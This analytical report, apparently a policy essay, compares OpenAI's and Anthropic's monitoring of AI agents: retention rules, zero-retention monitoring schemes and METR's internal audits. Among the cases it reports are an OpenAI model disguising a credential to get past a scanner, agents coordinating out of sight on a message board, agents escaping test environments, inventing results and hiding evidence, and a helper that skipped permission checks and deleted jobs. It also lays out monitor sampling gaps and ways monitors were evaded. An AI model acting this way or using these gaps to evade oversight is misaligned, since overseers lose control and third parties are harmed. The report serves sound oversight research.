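A flag raised after the action cannot protect the supplier's price list, no matter who reads the flag. OpenAI has taken a different approach with dots, the always-on agents it introduced at the end of September 2026. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "a separate check before dots act" and rules about what a dot may do by itself.

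A user gives a dot goals, and it keeps working on them between conversations. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a dot that noticed its tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot prepared the invoice, got approval and sent it. Dots can work with more than 4,000 apps, so an error can easily reach someone else's systems.

Each dot has its own browser and cloud computer. Because OpenAI hosts these, it is well placed to see what the agent does and to intervene. Dots can also control a personal computer if the user connects it, but OpenAI is less able to monitor the agent or intervene there.

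OpenAI has also restricted what a dot can do without being asked. In this mode, which OpenAI calls proactive research, the dot can read permitted sources and save private notes. Its research tools cannot send messages to other people, change content through connected apps or control a browser. Users can write Custom Rules to give a dot more or less freedom, but neither they nor the dot can override these limits, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*.

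These limits should prevent a dot from visiting strangers' websites on its own initiative. They no longer apply once the user assigns a task, when the dot can use its browser and computer. Built-in rules determine when it must ask for approval, and companies on the Enterprise plan can separately switch off cloud browsing, network access or computer use. Dots can also sign in with a user's saved passwords without the model seeing them. This protects the passwords but would not stop a dot from using a key it found on a public page.

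If the furniture maker had used a dot, the separate check might have stopped that before the key left OpenAI's machine. The check would still have had to recognise that the key belonged to someone else. Checking one action at a time may also miss a plan that becomes clear only over several steps, as happened when an internal OpenAI model disguised a credential to get past a scanner. A review of the whole conversation is better at catching such a plan but may come too late. Dots seem to have some protection of this kind as well. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* reports that safeguards can pause or stop a dot's work if they detect malicious instructions or behaviour.

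Dots are still a small part of customers' use. At launch, OpenAI offered them to Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to Business Premium users wherever ChatGPT is available. For Enterprise customers, they were a beta feature that was off by default. Developers who build agents on the API are responsible for adding any check that runs before an action, and OpenAI's guide recommends human approval for consequential actions.

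### How much is "most"?

On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of frontier models now extends to "most internal and external deployment settings". It claims full coverage only for its own staff's use of models with tools, so its claim about customers' use is much weaker.

The claim is compatible with the exceptions in OpenAI's documentation, because three of the four rows in the table above count as monitored, which is "most" of them. But the number of monitored settings is a poor measure of how much work is monitored. If half of all customers' agents used Chat Completions, OpenAI could monitor most settings and still miss half of the agents. "Monitor" also covers very different degrees of protection, from a pause with a full explanation to an alert that nobody has arranged to receive.

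Coverage may have grown during the autumn, or OpenAI may have changed how it counts. In late October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI's description of its internal system said only that an adjusted version covered part of its models' external use. Three weeks later, the company wrote that it covered "most". The GPT-6.2 system card doesn't make clear which explanation is right. In the passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says it has "expanded our misalignment monitoring and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation". The phrase "for internal training and evaluation" could apply to the monitoring as well as the containment, so the expansion may have been only internal.

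Figures for the share of tool-using traffic that OpenAI monitors, and the share it can stop, would be more informative. Outsiders would still need to check those figures, because OpenAI's monitoring of its internal Codex traffic turned out to have a gap. The monitoring of customer traffic has more gaps by design, so an outside test of it would be at least as useful as METR and Redwood Research's test of the internal system.

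## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and its revision

OpenAI designed its misalignment monitoring of Astra to catch agents that stray from their users' instructions. Anthropic began monitoring customers because it worried that people would use Claude to attack others, and by late 2025 it had detected a serious case of this.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions.

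The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. According to its report, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but the deception had hidden the campaign long enough for it to get under way. Anthropic gave no start date, so outsiders can't tell whether detection took days or months. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

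This was misuse, because people chose the targets and wanted the break-ins. Claude did broadly what they asked, although they had lied about the purpose. The exception was that it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, which hindered the attack.

### What the June rule required

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would require all prompts to and outputs from its Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days. Mythos-class is its name for a tier of especially capable models, at first Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cyber and biological work, that allow Anthropic to offer it more widely. The rule took effect on 9 June and applied on every platform that offered the models. Anthropic describes 30 days as a minimum, after which it deletes the data automatically unless a safety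 investigation or legal duty requires keeping it.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, none of the company's staff can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each review is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic also said it would not train its models on the data.

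The rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans and from companies using its chat product under ordinary terms. It affected organisations that had arranged zero data retention (ZDR), whether they used Claude through Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These organisations could still use other Claude models without retention, but they had to turn retention on to use a Mythos-class model. They usually did this in a separate workspace so that the rest of their work kept ZDR. On Anthropic's API, a request to Fable 5 from a workspace without retention returned an error.

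Anthropic says it handles the retained data itself on its own API and on Claude Platform on AWS, while on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the data stay in the cloud provider's environment. This seems slightly inconsistent with Google Cloud's requirement that customers share prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Perhaps Google stores the records and gives Anthropic access to some of them.

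### Attacks that only show across many requests

Anthropic argued that a check which reads one exchange and then discards it will miss some attacks, however good the check is. Its simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each variation independently has a 0.5% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%, chance of at least one success. Any one of these prompts might just look odd, but the attack is obvious to a system that analyzes all 500 together.

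Espionage and extortion campaigns are harder to recognise because their parts may not resemble one another. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

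The rule changed only corporate contracts with ZDR, and one could object that state-backed hackers are unlikely to hold one. Anthropic answers that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials belonging to enterprise customers. If a thief uses a bank's access key, the requests appear to come from the bank and each may be ordinary, so the theft becomes visible only when somebody compares the new traffic with the bank's usual traffic. This seems to me the best argument for applying the rule to respectable companies, though Anthropic has not said how often such thefts happen.

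The argument supports keeping records for some time but doesn't establish how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never claimed 30 days was the necessary period. An hour of records might be enough to catch a burst of 500 similar prompts, while an intruder who does a little work every few weeks could stay hidden even with 30 days of records.

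### Customers who could not agree

Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes Anthropic's prediction that the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, kept offering ZDR to eligible customers of its most advanced models, and in August it previewed a system to detect patterns of misuse without giving up ZDR, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

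According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers' objections were largely practical. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, understood why Anthropic wanted the records but found it hard to use a model on those terms. If Anthropic kept their data, they had to treat Anthropic as another trusted vendor, which meant telling all of their own customers, rewriting contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and auditing.

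They also cared about who would read a flagged conversation. According to Help Net Security, the customers objected to the reviewer, not to review itself. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, a bank's may contain information that could move a share price, and a drug company's may contain safety reports. Strict rules govern who may see this material. The companies already had staff trained and cleared to handle it, and wanted them to do the reviewing instead of Anthropic's staff.

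Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, but these were large companies that had chosen to help design a solution. Their views may not represent everyone's, because firms that object to any automated reading of their prompts had less reason to take part.

### The models that escaped the rule

Anthropic announced its revision on 1 September. The company said it would build a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the newly released Fable 5.1 with ZDR until EFS was ready. Anthropic did not mention the Mythos models in the offer.

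This was a temporary exemption for certain customers, and the models stayed on Anthropic's list. By early December, that list contained versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. It included no Opus or Sonnet models, so ZDR customers can use those without the 30-day requirement. Anthropic had said in June that it would extend the rule to future models with similar capabilities, so it could in principle add a new Opus model to the list.

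The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Under EFS, customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but on their own cloud storage. The retention requirement did lapse for customers with the exemption from September until they moved to EFS. During that time, they could use Fable under the kind of arrangement that Anthropic had called insufficient in June, though Anthropic presumably still checked their requests one at a time. Anthropic has not said how many customers took up the offer, so the size of this gap is unknown.

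### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible organisations as a public beta on 23 November, a few days after its shares began trading. The beta works with Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is due later.

After the model answers a request from a customer's software, the system writes an encrypted record to a storage account the customer rents from Amazon or Google. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the product's documentation, reports that the record can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning. Anthropic deletes its temporary copy. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit log. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the customer pays the cloud provider for storage.

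Software later searches the stored records for patterns. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs this software, and the data never leave the provider's environment. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that there would be "occasional 15-minute scans". That most naturally means a scan takes 15 minutes, so it is unclear how often scans happen. Anthropic also says the software analyses a "rolling window" of traffic, but as of September it had not said how long the window is. Without both figures, it is hard to estimate how much damage an attacker could do before a scan, or how far apart the attacker would have to space the work to avoid detection.

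If the software finds possible misuse, it creates a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the case contains a category of harm, its status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team can collect it from the company's storage or through an API, and feed it into their existing security alert software. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the conversation behind it. For example, Anthropic might learn that a particular bank has a suspected cyber case, but not who the target was.

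It is less clear how much the customer can read. Abdullahi writes that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Exame says the stored records are in a protected form that the team cannot read directly, and the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. Both accounts could be right if the customer also keeps ordinary logs and uses the identifiers to find the conversation there, or if flagged records can be made readable. A customer with neither ordinary logs nor a way to read flagged records could not investigate an alert.

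| | Older form of ZDR | June rule | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where unflagged conversations are kept | Nowhere, once the model has answered | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's own cloud storage |
| How long | Not kept | At least 30 days | 30 days |
| What automated checks can compare | Each request by itself | Requests over time and across accounts | Requests within a rolling window |
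| Which people can review flagged content | Unclear | A small group at Anthropic | The customer's staff |

EFS covers only part of an agent's work. It applies to the Messages API, the ordinary way to send Claude a request. According to Anthropic, it works with tools that run on the customer's machines, such as a command line or a browser. It doesn't cover Anthropic's hosted code runner or a connector that links Claude directly to outside services. Customers can still use both, but their data then follow Anthropic's standard retention policy. Claude Managed Agents, the hosted service for complete agents, doesn't run under EFS at all.

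This encourages customers to choose the set-up where the lab sees the least of what happens on a third-party system. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the scans include the customer's network logs.

### What detection gained and lost

EFS is a clear improvement on the older form of ZDR. It lets software look for an attack across many requests, and a record now exists for 30 days, where previously there was none.

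The comparison with the June rule is closer. A bank's own security team may well judge a flag better than Anthropic would, because it knows whether the bank had ordered a test of its defences that week or whether the employee behind the account was on holiday, and it can phone that employee. A monitoring rule also doesn't cover customers who refuse the product. If a regulated company responded to the June rule by staying on an older model with ZDR, Anthropic could see no more of its work than before.

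On the other hand, Anthropic can no longer read a flagged conversation and use it to trace related activity. In 2025 it spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign, and could warn the victims because it knew who they were. Under EFS, an alert gives it a category and some identifiers. If an attacker used keys stolen from five companies, the evidence would be split among those companies' storage. Anthropic might notice five alerts at about the same time, but its staff couldn't compare the conversations.

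Anthropic may also find it harder to improve the monitor because it has promised not to train its models or classifiers on the data. It therefore depends on customers to report false alarms. Nobody will report attacks that the scans missed unless they are discovered some other way.

The new arrangement also lets the customer decide first how to respond to an alert, even when the customer is at fault. This works well when a key has been stolen, since the customer is a victim and wants the thief out. It works less well if an employee, with a manager's approval, is using Claude to spy on a competitor. Anthropic would know there had been an alert and could ask questions, but it would have to rely on the customer's answers.

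The records may do third parties little good. Suppose a large retailer uses EFS, and its agent uses an exposed key to take a timber supplier's price list. No scan flags it. When the supplier complains three weeks later, the record still exists, which is better than under the older ZDR. But Anthropic's staff can't read it, and if Exame is right, the retailer's staff can't read it directly either. The investigation would again depend on whatever ordinary logs the retailer had kept.

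I think EFS will catch more than the June rule would have, because the companies it was built for are more likely to use it. This is a guess about how customers will behave, and Anthropic has not published detection rates for either arrangement.

### Misuse, or the model's own actions too?

Anthropic justified the June rule as a defence against misuse, citing jailbreaking, espionage and extortion. In the September announcement it added that its most capable models have the potential for "autonomous misbehavior", and mentioned agents that act destructively on their own. By then it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. But the signals it said EFS would look for were still signs of misuse: attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and indications of stolen credentials.

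The November descriptions go further. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring can also help identify agents that act beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database or an external system without authorisation. Exame describes the same two aims. EFS is therefore now said to do some misalignment monitoring, with break-ins to third-party systems as a stated example.

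The scans should have much of the material they need for this, since the stored records can include the user's instructions and the model's reasoning. It is less clear that they would flag an ordinary case. A system built to detect misuse has a good chance of catching an agent that exploits a software flaw, because that looks like an attack whoever ordered it. It may miss a case like that of the retailer's agent, which only logged in with a working key.

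The published descriptions also do not say that a Safety Case stops the agent. Anthropic's real-time safeguards still apply to each request, but the new layer works from stored records and leaves the response to the customer. OpenAI's system for Astra can at least refuse the agent's next request in some API formats. With EFS, an agent that took actions it shouldn't on a third-party system could continue until someone on the customer's security team read the alert and shut it down.

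## OpenAI's zero data retention and Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, ten weeks after Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. It also admitted that a monitor that examines one request at a time will miss some serious risks. Its solution was Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system meant to examine related requests together without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

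### Why OpenAI kept ZDR

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives customers' obligations as the main reason for the offer. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI writes that some recent deployments required customers to let their AI provider keep sensitive content, which many organisations cannot reconcile with their security duties or their commitments to the people they serve. OpenAI's customers handle financial records, health data, business plans and unpublished research, and they had told the company that "they need predictability about how their content will be protected".

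Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) quotes one of these customers, Zach Powers, head of security at the healthcare company Abridge, as saying that protecting sensitive data is fundamental to earning the trust of clinicians and patients. Powers was helping OpenAI shape its practices, so he was unlikely to criticize them harshly, but Anthropic's customers had objected to its 30-day rule on similar grounds.

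### Who is eligible, and the exceptions

ZDR is available to API customers, but it is not the default. A customer needs OpenAI's approval, must accept additional requirements, and is responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. It can then turn ZDR on for the whole organisation or for single projects. OpenAI's documentation of late November contains several exceptions:

- **Services that need stored data.** The dedicated agents interface, file storage, batch jobs and fine-tuning are not eligible.
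- **Short-lived copies.** OpenAI keeps a response for about ten minutes if the customer runs a request in the background, and may keep an encrypted cache for up to 24 hours.
- **Suspected child sexual abuse images.** OpenAI keeps flagged images so that staff can review them, because the law requires it to report such material.
- **Other companies' systems.** When an agent sends data to a third-party service, that service's retention policy applies.
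- **Withdrawal by OpenAI.** After written notice, OpenAI can make a particular model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer.

Withdrawal can take two forms. Under "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content its classifiers flag.

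OpenAI therefore does not guarantee ZDR to every approved customer for every model. If a company's own staff are attacking someone, the advance notice gives them time to move to another provider.

### Four harmless requests

Suppose the furniture maker from the earlier example has ZDR and asks its agent when a timber order will arrive. The supplier's website returns an error. The furniture maker's software splits the job among several helpers, each with a new conversation, so OpenAI receives four separate requests over an afternoon:

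1. Explain an error message from a web server, which happens to reveal what software the server runs.
2. Summarise the published security notices for that software.
3. Write a script that looks up a range of order numbers and records which ones exist.
4. Turn 300 delivery records into a table.

An engineer repairing her own company's website might send the first two requests, and a company testing its own order system might send the third. The fourth is clerical work. Together, they suggest that an agent studied a stranger's server, searched for a weakness, tried other customers' order numbers and obtained their records. A monitor that keeps no record of each request after checking it can't link the four.

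Under ZDR, a monitor can still see a whole sequence like this if it happens in one unbroken conversation, because each new request normally includes the earlier steps.

Connecting the four requests could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one such job in 10,000 is an intrusion, and that each request is five times as common in intrusions as in honest work. A monitor that flagged jobs based on one request would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every real intrusion. If the monitor could connect all four, and each counted as independent evidence, the odds of an intrusion would rise from the initial one in 10,000 by a factor of 5⁴, or 625, leaving about 16 false alarms for every real intrusion. That would be accurate enough to justify a closer look at a job, but not to close the customer's account.

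### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's August post only outlines PSP. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a late-September article by the consultancy Convective, adds details from OpenAI's developer guide.

The customer sets up storage with Amazon or Microsoft and configures it not to delete the safety records early. OpenAI's classifiers then check each request as before. If a classifier refers an exchange for further review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location, but no copy of the record. If the customer also manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record.

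Next, automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's examples of misuse include repeatedly probing its safeguards, coordinating across accounts, and disguising a threat as routine research. If the software identifies a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the customer.

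The software has to read the records to compare them, so the privacy promise only restricts access by OpenAI's staff. In the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, names some techniques that could make such a promise enforceable. One is confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware that shields it from whoever operates the machine. Another is remote attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running. With both, a customer could release its key only to an approved safety program. PSP may well work roughly like this.

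If Convective's account is complete, the selection step is a weakness. None of the four requests in the example looks harmful, so the classifiers might not refer any of them. Sampling would rarely help. OpenAI samples 5% of the unflagged traffic from many of its own agents, and if PSP sampled single requests at that rate, it would have a 1.4% chance of keeping at least two of the four. OpenAI could avoid the problem by referring requests on slight suspicion, sampling whole sessions, or keeping more in its index. Otherwise, PSP will be better at following up a suspicious request than at noticing a pattern across requests that each look harmless.

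OpenAI also wants PSP to catch an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop, a risk that involves no malicious user. This makes PSP partly a misalignment monitor. Here, too, the software needs records from before and after the instruction, and these may be in different conversations.

OpenAI describes this risk as a departure from the user's intent, a definition that does not cover objections from third parties. When the administrator of DseWiki deleted the pages that OpenAI's agents had written in May, the agents had good reason to stop, but no user had told them to. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra can stop an agent in some cases, but OpenAI does not describe PSP as able to do this.

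### The rollout, and private inference

OpenAI began rolling PSP out to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper the same month, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper. The documentation still lists ordinary ZDR alongside ZDR with PSP, which suggests that customers can have ZDR without PSP. If so, some ZDR traffic gets only the older checks.

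OpenAI is also testing private inference, which protects data while the model processes it. Under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI's servers process the prompt in readable form and then delete it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) explains that private inference keeps prompts and responses encrypted during processing, inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. Apple uses a similar approach for Siri requests that it processes in the cloud.

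OpenAI introduced private inference at its developer conference on 29 September. On 25 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had begun testing it. The product is in alpha, and OpenAI has not published a price. The project's leader called the test a first stage and said OpenAI was preparing more computing capacity for a larger launch, but OpenAI has not given a date for that launch.

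Monitoring can continue under private inference, but the monitor would have to run inside the protected hardware too. OpenAI sells private inference and PSP as two parts of one package, so it presumably intends to keep checking requests. The checks could be harder to maintain, because attestation lets a customer trust a particular version of a program, while a monitor needs frequent changes as attackers find ways around it. The customer must either approve each new version, which is slow, or trust OpenAI to change the program, which weakens the guarantee. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the challenges of these systems.

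### Resolving an alert that OpenAI cannot read

Suppose a bank's security team uses an OpenAI model to test the bank's own website, and OpenAI receives an alert for a severe cyber risk. The bank replies that it authorised the test, and it can prove this by sending OpenAI the relevant records. OpenAI invites customers to share such records if they want to appeal or explain legitimate activity. But if the records contain account holders' details, the bank may not be allowed to share them. OpenAI must then accept the bank's word or risk penalising a customer that did nothing wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about false positives beyond inviting customers to share records.

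A customer's refusal to share its records would be weak evidence of guilt. Companies choose ZDR because they often can't share their records, so innocent customers may refuse too. A guilty customer might also share a few harmless records and withhold the rest. OpenAI's index could show that other records exist, but not what they contain.

Missed intrusions are even harder to check than false alarms, because customers have little reason to look for intrusions that raised no alert. OpenAI cannot read the unflagged conversations, and an outside auditor would need the customer's permission. Attestation would prove that the approved program ran, but not that it recognises break-ins. OpenAI could partly measure detection by running simulated intrusions through a consenting customer's account and publishing how many PSP caught.

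Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, also considers verification the main difficulty. He told CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the design is entirely feasible, since security teams have long worked with indicators derived from data they do not keep. He objects that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without reducing it. He said that PSP is a way to detect abuse, and OpenAI does not claim it gives companies a forensic record.

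OpenAI's answer is essentially that customers can investigate with the information in their own systems, and that they asked for control over this information. This is a good answer for a bank. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, expects such designs to make it easier for financial and healthcare companies to adopt AI, although each would still have to check its own legal duties. But a small company that relied on PSP's records instead of keeping its own logs might have only the exchanges that PSP selected. OpenAI also could not warn the timber supplier unless the customer revealed whose server the alert concerned.

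### Comparison with Anthropic's design

In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

| | OpenAI's PSP with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer's storage receives | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects | Prompts and responses generally |
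| How long the records last | 30 days | 30 days |
| What the lab learns from an alert | Category and severity | Category and identifiers, but no content |
| Who investigates first | The customer | The customer |
| Status in late November 2026 | Phased rollout | Public beta |

The main remaining difference is how much each system stores. EFS should be more likely to connect the four requests in the example, because it keeps all of them at least temporarily. PSP leaves the customer with a smaller store of sensitive records to protect. OpenAI can also read flagged content in severe cases through Safety Retention, but it must first withdraw the customer's ZDR.

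### Whether labs compete by monitoring less

The events of the summer fit an argument about incentives. Customers bear much of the burden of monitoring, through legal work, storage and the risk that somebody reads their secrets, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the contract, such as the timber supplier. If only one lab requires retention, a regulated company can go to a competitor, but if every lab required it, the company would have to accept it or do without the best models. Each lab therefore has a reason to require less retention than its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept records.

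In June, Anthropic had warned that its retention rule could hurt its business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and it made its August announcement while preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to reports cited by The Indian Express, after a quarter in which it had grown more slowly than Anthropic. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models without retention until EFS was ready.

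This sequence suggests that competition caused the change, but does not prove it. Anthropic had also heard practical objections from its customers, and may have concluded that it could get most of the safety benefit in another way. The two companies also weren't simply racing to monitor less, since both are replacing checks on single requests with systems that compare many. A customer that moves from ordinary ZDR to either system gets more monitoring than before. Labs have selfish reasons to want more monitoring, since a serious attack through their products could bring lawsuits and new regulation, and customers want someone to notice if their keys are stolen.

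Labs probably have the strongest incentive to cut back on monitoring where an agent harms a third party and its user is happy with the result. The customer has little reason to pay for the monitoring and may prefer that the lab never finds out. Competition also favours privacy over monitoring, because buyers can compare it more easily. A company choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic can read in the contract who may see its data, but neither lab publishes how many intrusions its system would catch.

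## Monitoring at other developers, on cloud platforms and for open-weight models

Companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic also have agents that can reach third-party systems. Google, Meta and xAI develop frontier models, cloud companies resell several labs' models, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The best outside comparison of the large developers covers only how they monitor agents used inside their own companies.

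### METR's assessment of four companies

In February and March 2026, METR, whose staff later investigated the Hugging Face breach, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how staff used those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the central question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission.

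METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust ones to become much more plausible within months.

The condition about an active investigation matters. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through a message board that responders had found in June but not pursued. Those agents were in testing, which METR's assessment did not focus on, but the episode suggests that a large group of agents can do a lot when nobody is actively investigating.

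The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also collected 44 examples of misbehaviour, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide evidence. METR took them from published safety reports, private reports by the companies and cases of cheating on its own tasks, so the count is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in everyday work. Agents routinely overstepped or deceived to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

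The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and an agent could in principle disable or fool them. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they have to write out their reasoning to do anything that difficult.

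This reassurance is weaker for simple intrusions. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on safety at Google DeepMind, agree in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that a model's written reasoning is informative when a task is too hard to do without it, but say it is frequently unfaithful on easy tasks. Unlike disabling a monitor, logging in with a key that somebody left in public is easy, and an agent may do it without writing much about it.

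METR and Redwood Research later tested OpenAI's monitoring system and, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, estimated that it was set up to cover only about 75% to 94% of what agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models did inside the company. OpenAI and the testers found that roughly 10% of eligible Codex traffic went unreviewed between May and July. If the same share of all eligible traffic went unreviewed, the monitors covered about 68% to 85% of the total. The testers also found that Codex agents could, in principle, get round their restrictions and do anything the employee running them was allowed to do, which for many engineers would include logging in to outside services.

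### Anthropic's coverage of its own agents

Anthropic has published much more detailed figures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report covering February to July, lists how much internal traffic Anthropic's two offline monitors sampled. Both monitors are Claude models that review records after the work is done.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
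|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | The model's output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

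The sampling is heaviest where Anthropic's staff do most of their agent work. Roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds at some point reached the monitor that reads both prompt and output. Another automated step removes false alarms, and researchers then examine about 50 cases a week.

The coverage in the first row is less complete than it looks, because a monitor that reads only the output has to judge an action without the instructions behind it. If an agent logs in to a supplier's server, the output shows the login but may not show whether the employee supplied the password.

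Monitoring covers very little of the activity in the fourth row. Suppose an agent's job takes 100 requests and Anthropic samples each one independently at 0.2%. The monitor has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of checking any part of the job, and a 1 in 500 chance of checking the one request in which the agent used a stranger's key. According to the blogger, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in this category, during testing rather than in staff's everyday work.

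Some internal use at Anthropic had no monitoring. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start helpers that skipped the usual permission checks, and one helper deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. No third-party system was involved, but if the helper had instead copied a file from someone else's server, nothing would have gone missing and Anthropic might never have known.

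Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes what the company changed after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic admits that its earlier monitoring work had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside evaluators. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

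The changes differ by setting:

- **Evaluations.** A new classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- **Training.** Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and added a similar classifier, modified so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. Some environments stayed paused.
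- **Internal deployment.** Offline monitoring now covers "most other forms" of agent use with frontier models. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

A classifier that acts before the tool call can protect a third party's server, which most of OpenAI's asynchronous monitoring cannot. It probably works best where the rules are simple, such as in a sealed test where any internet connection is a violation. An agent helping an engineer makes legitimate connections all day, so Anthropic reviews most of its internal deployment after the fact, although it uses sandboxes or live classifiers for the most autonomous agents.

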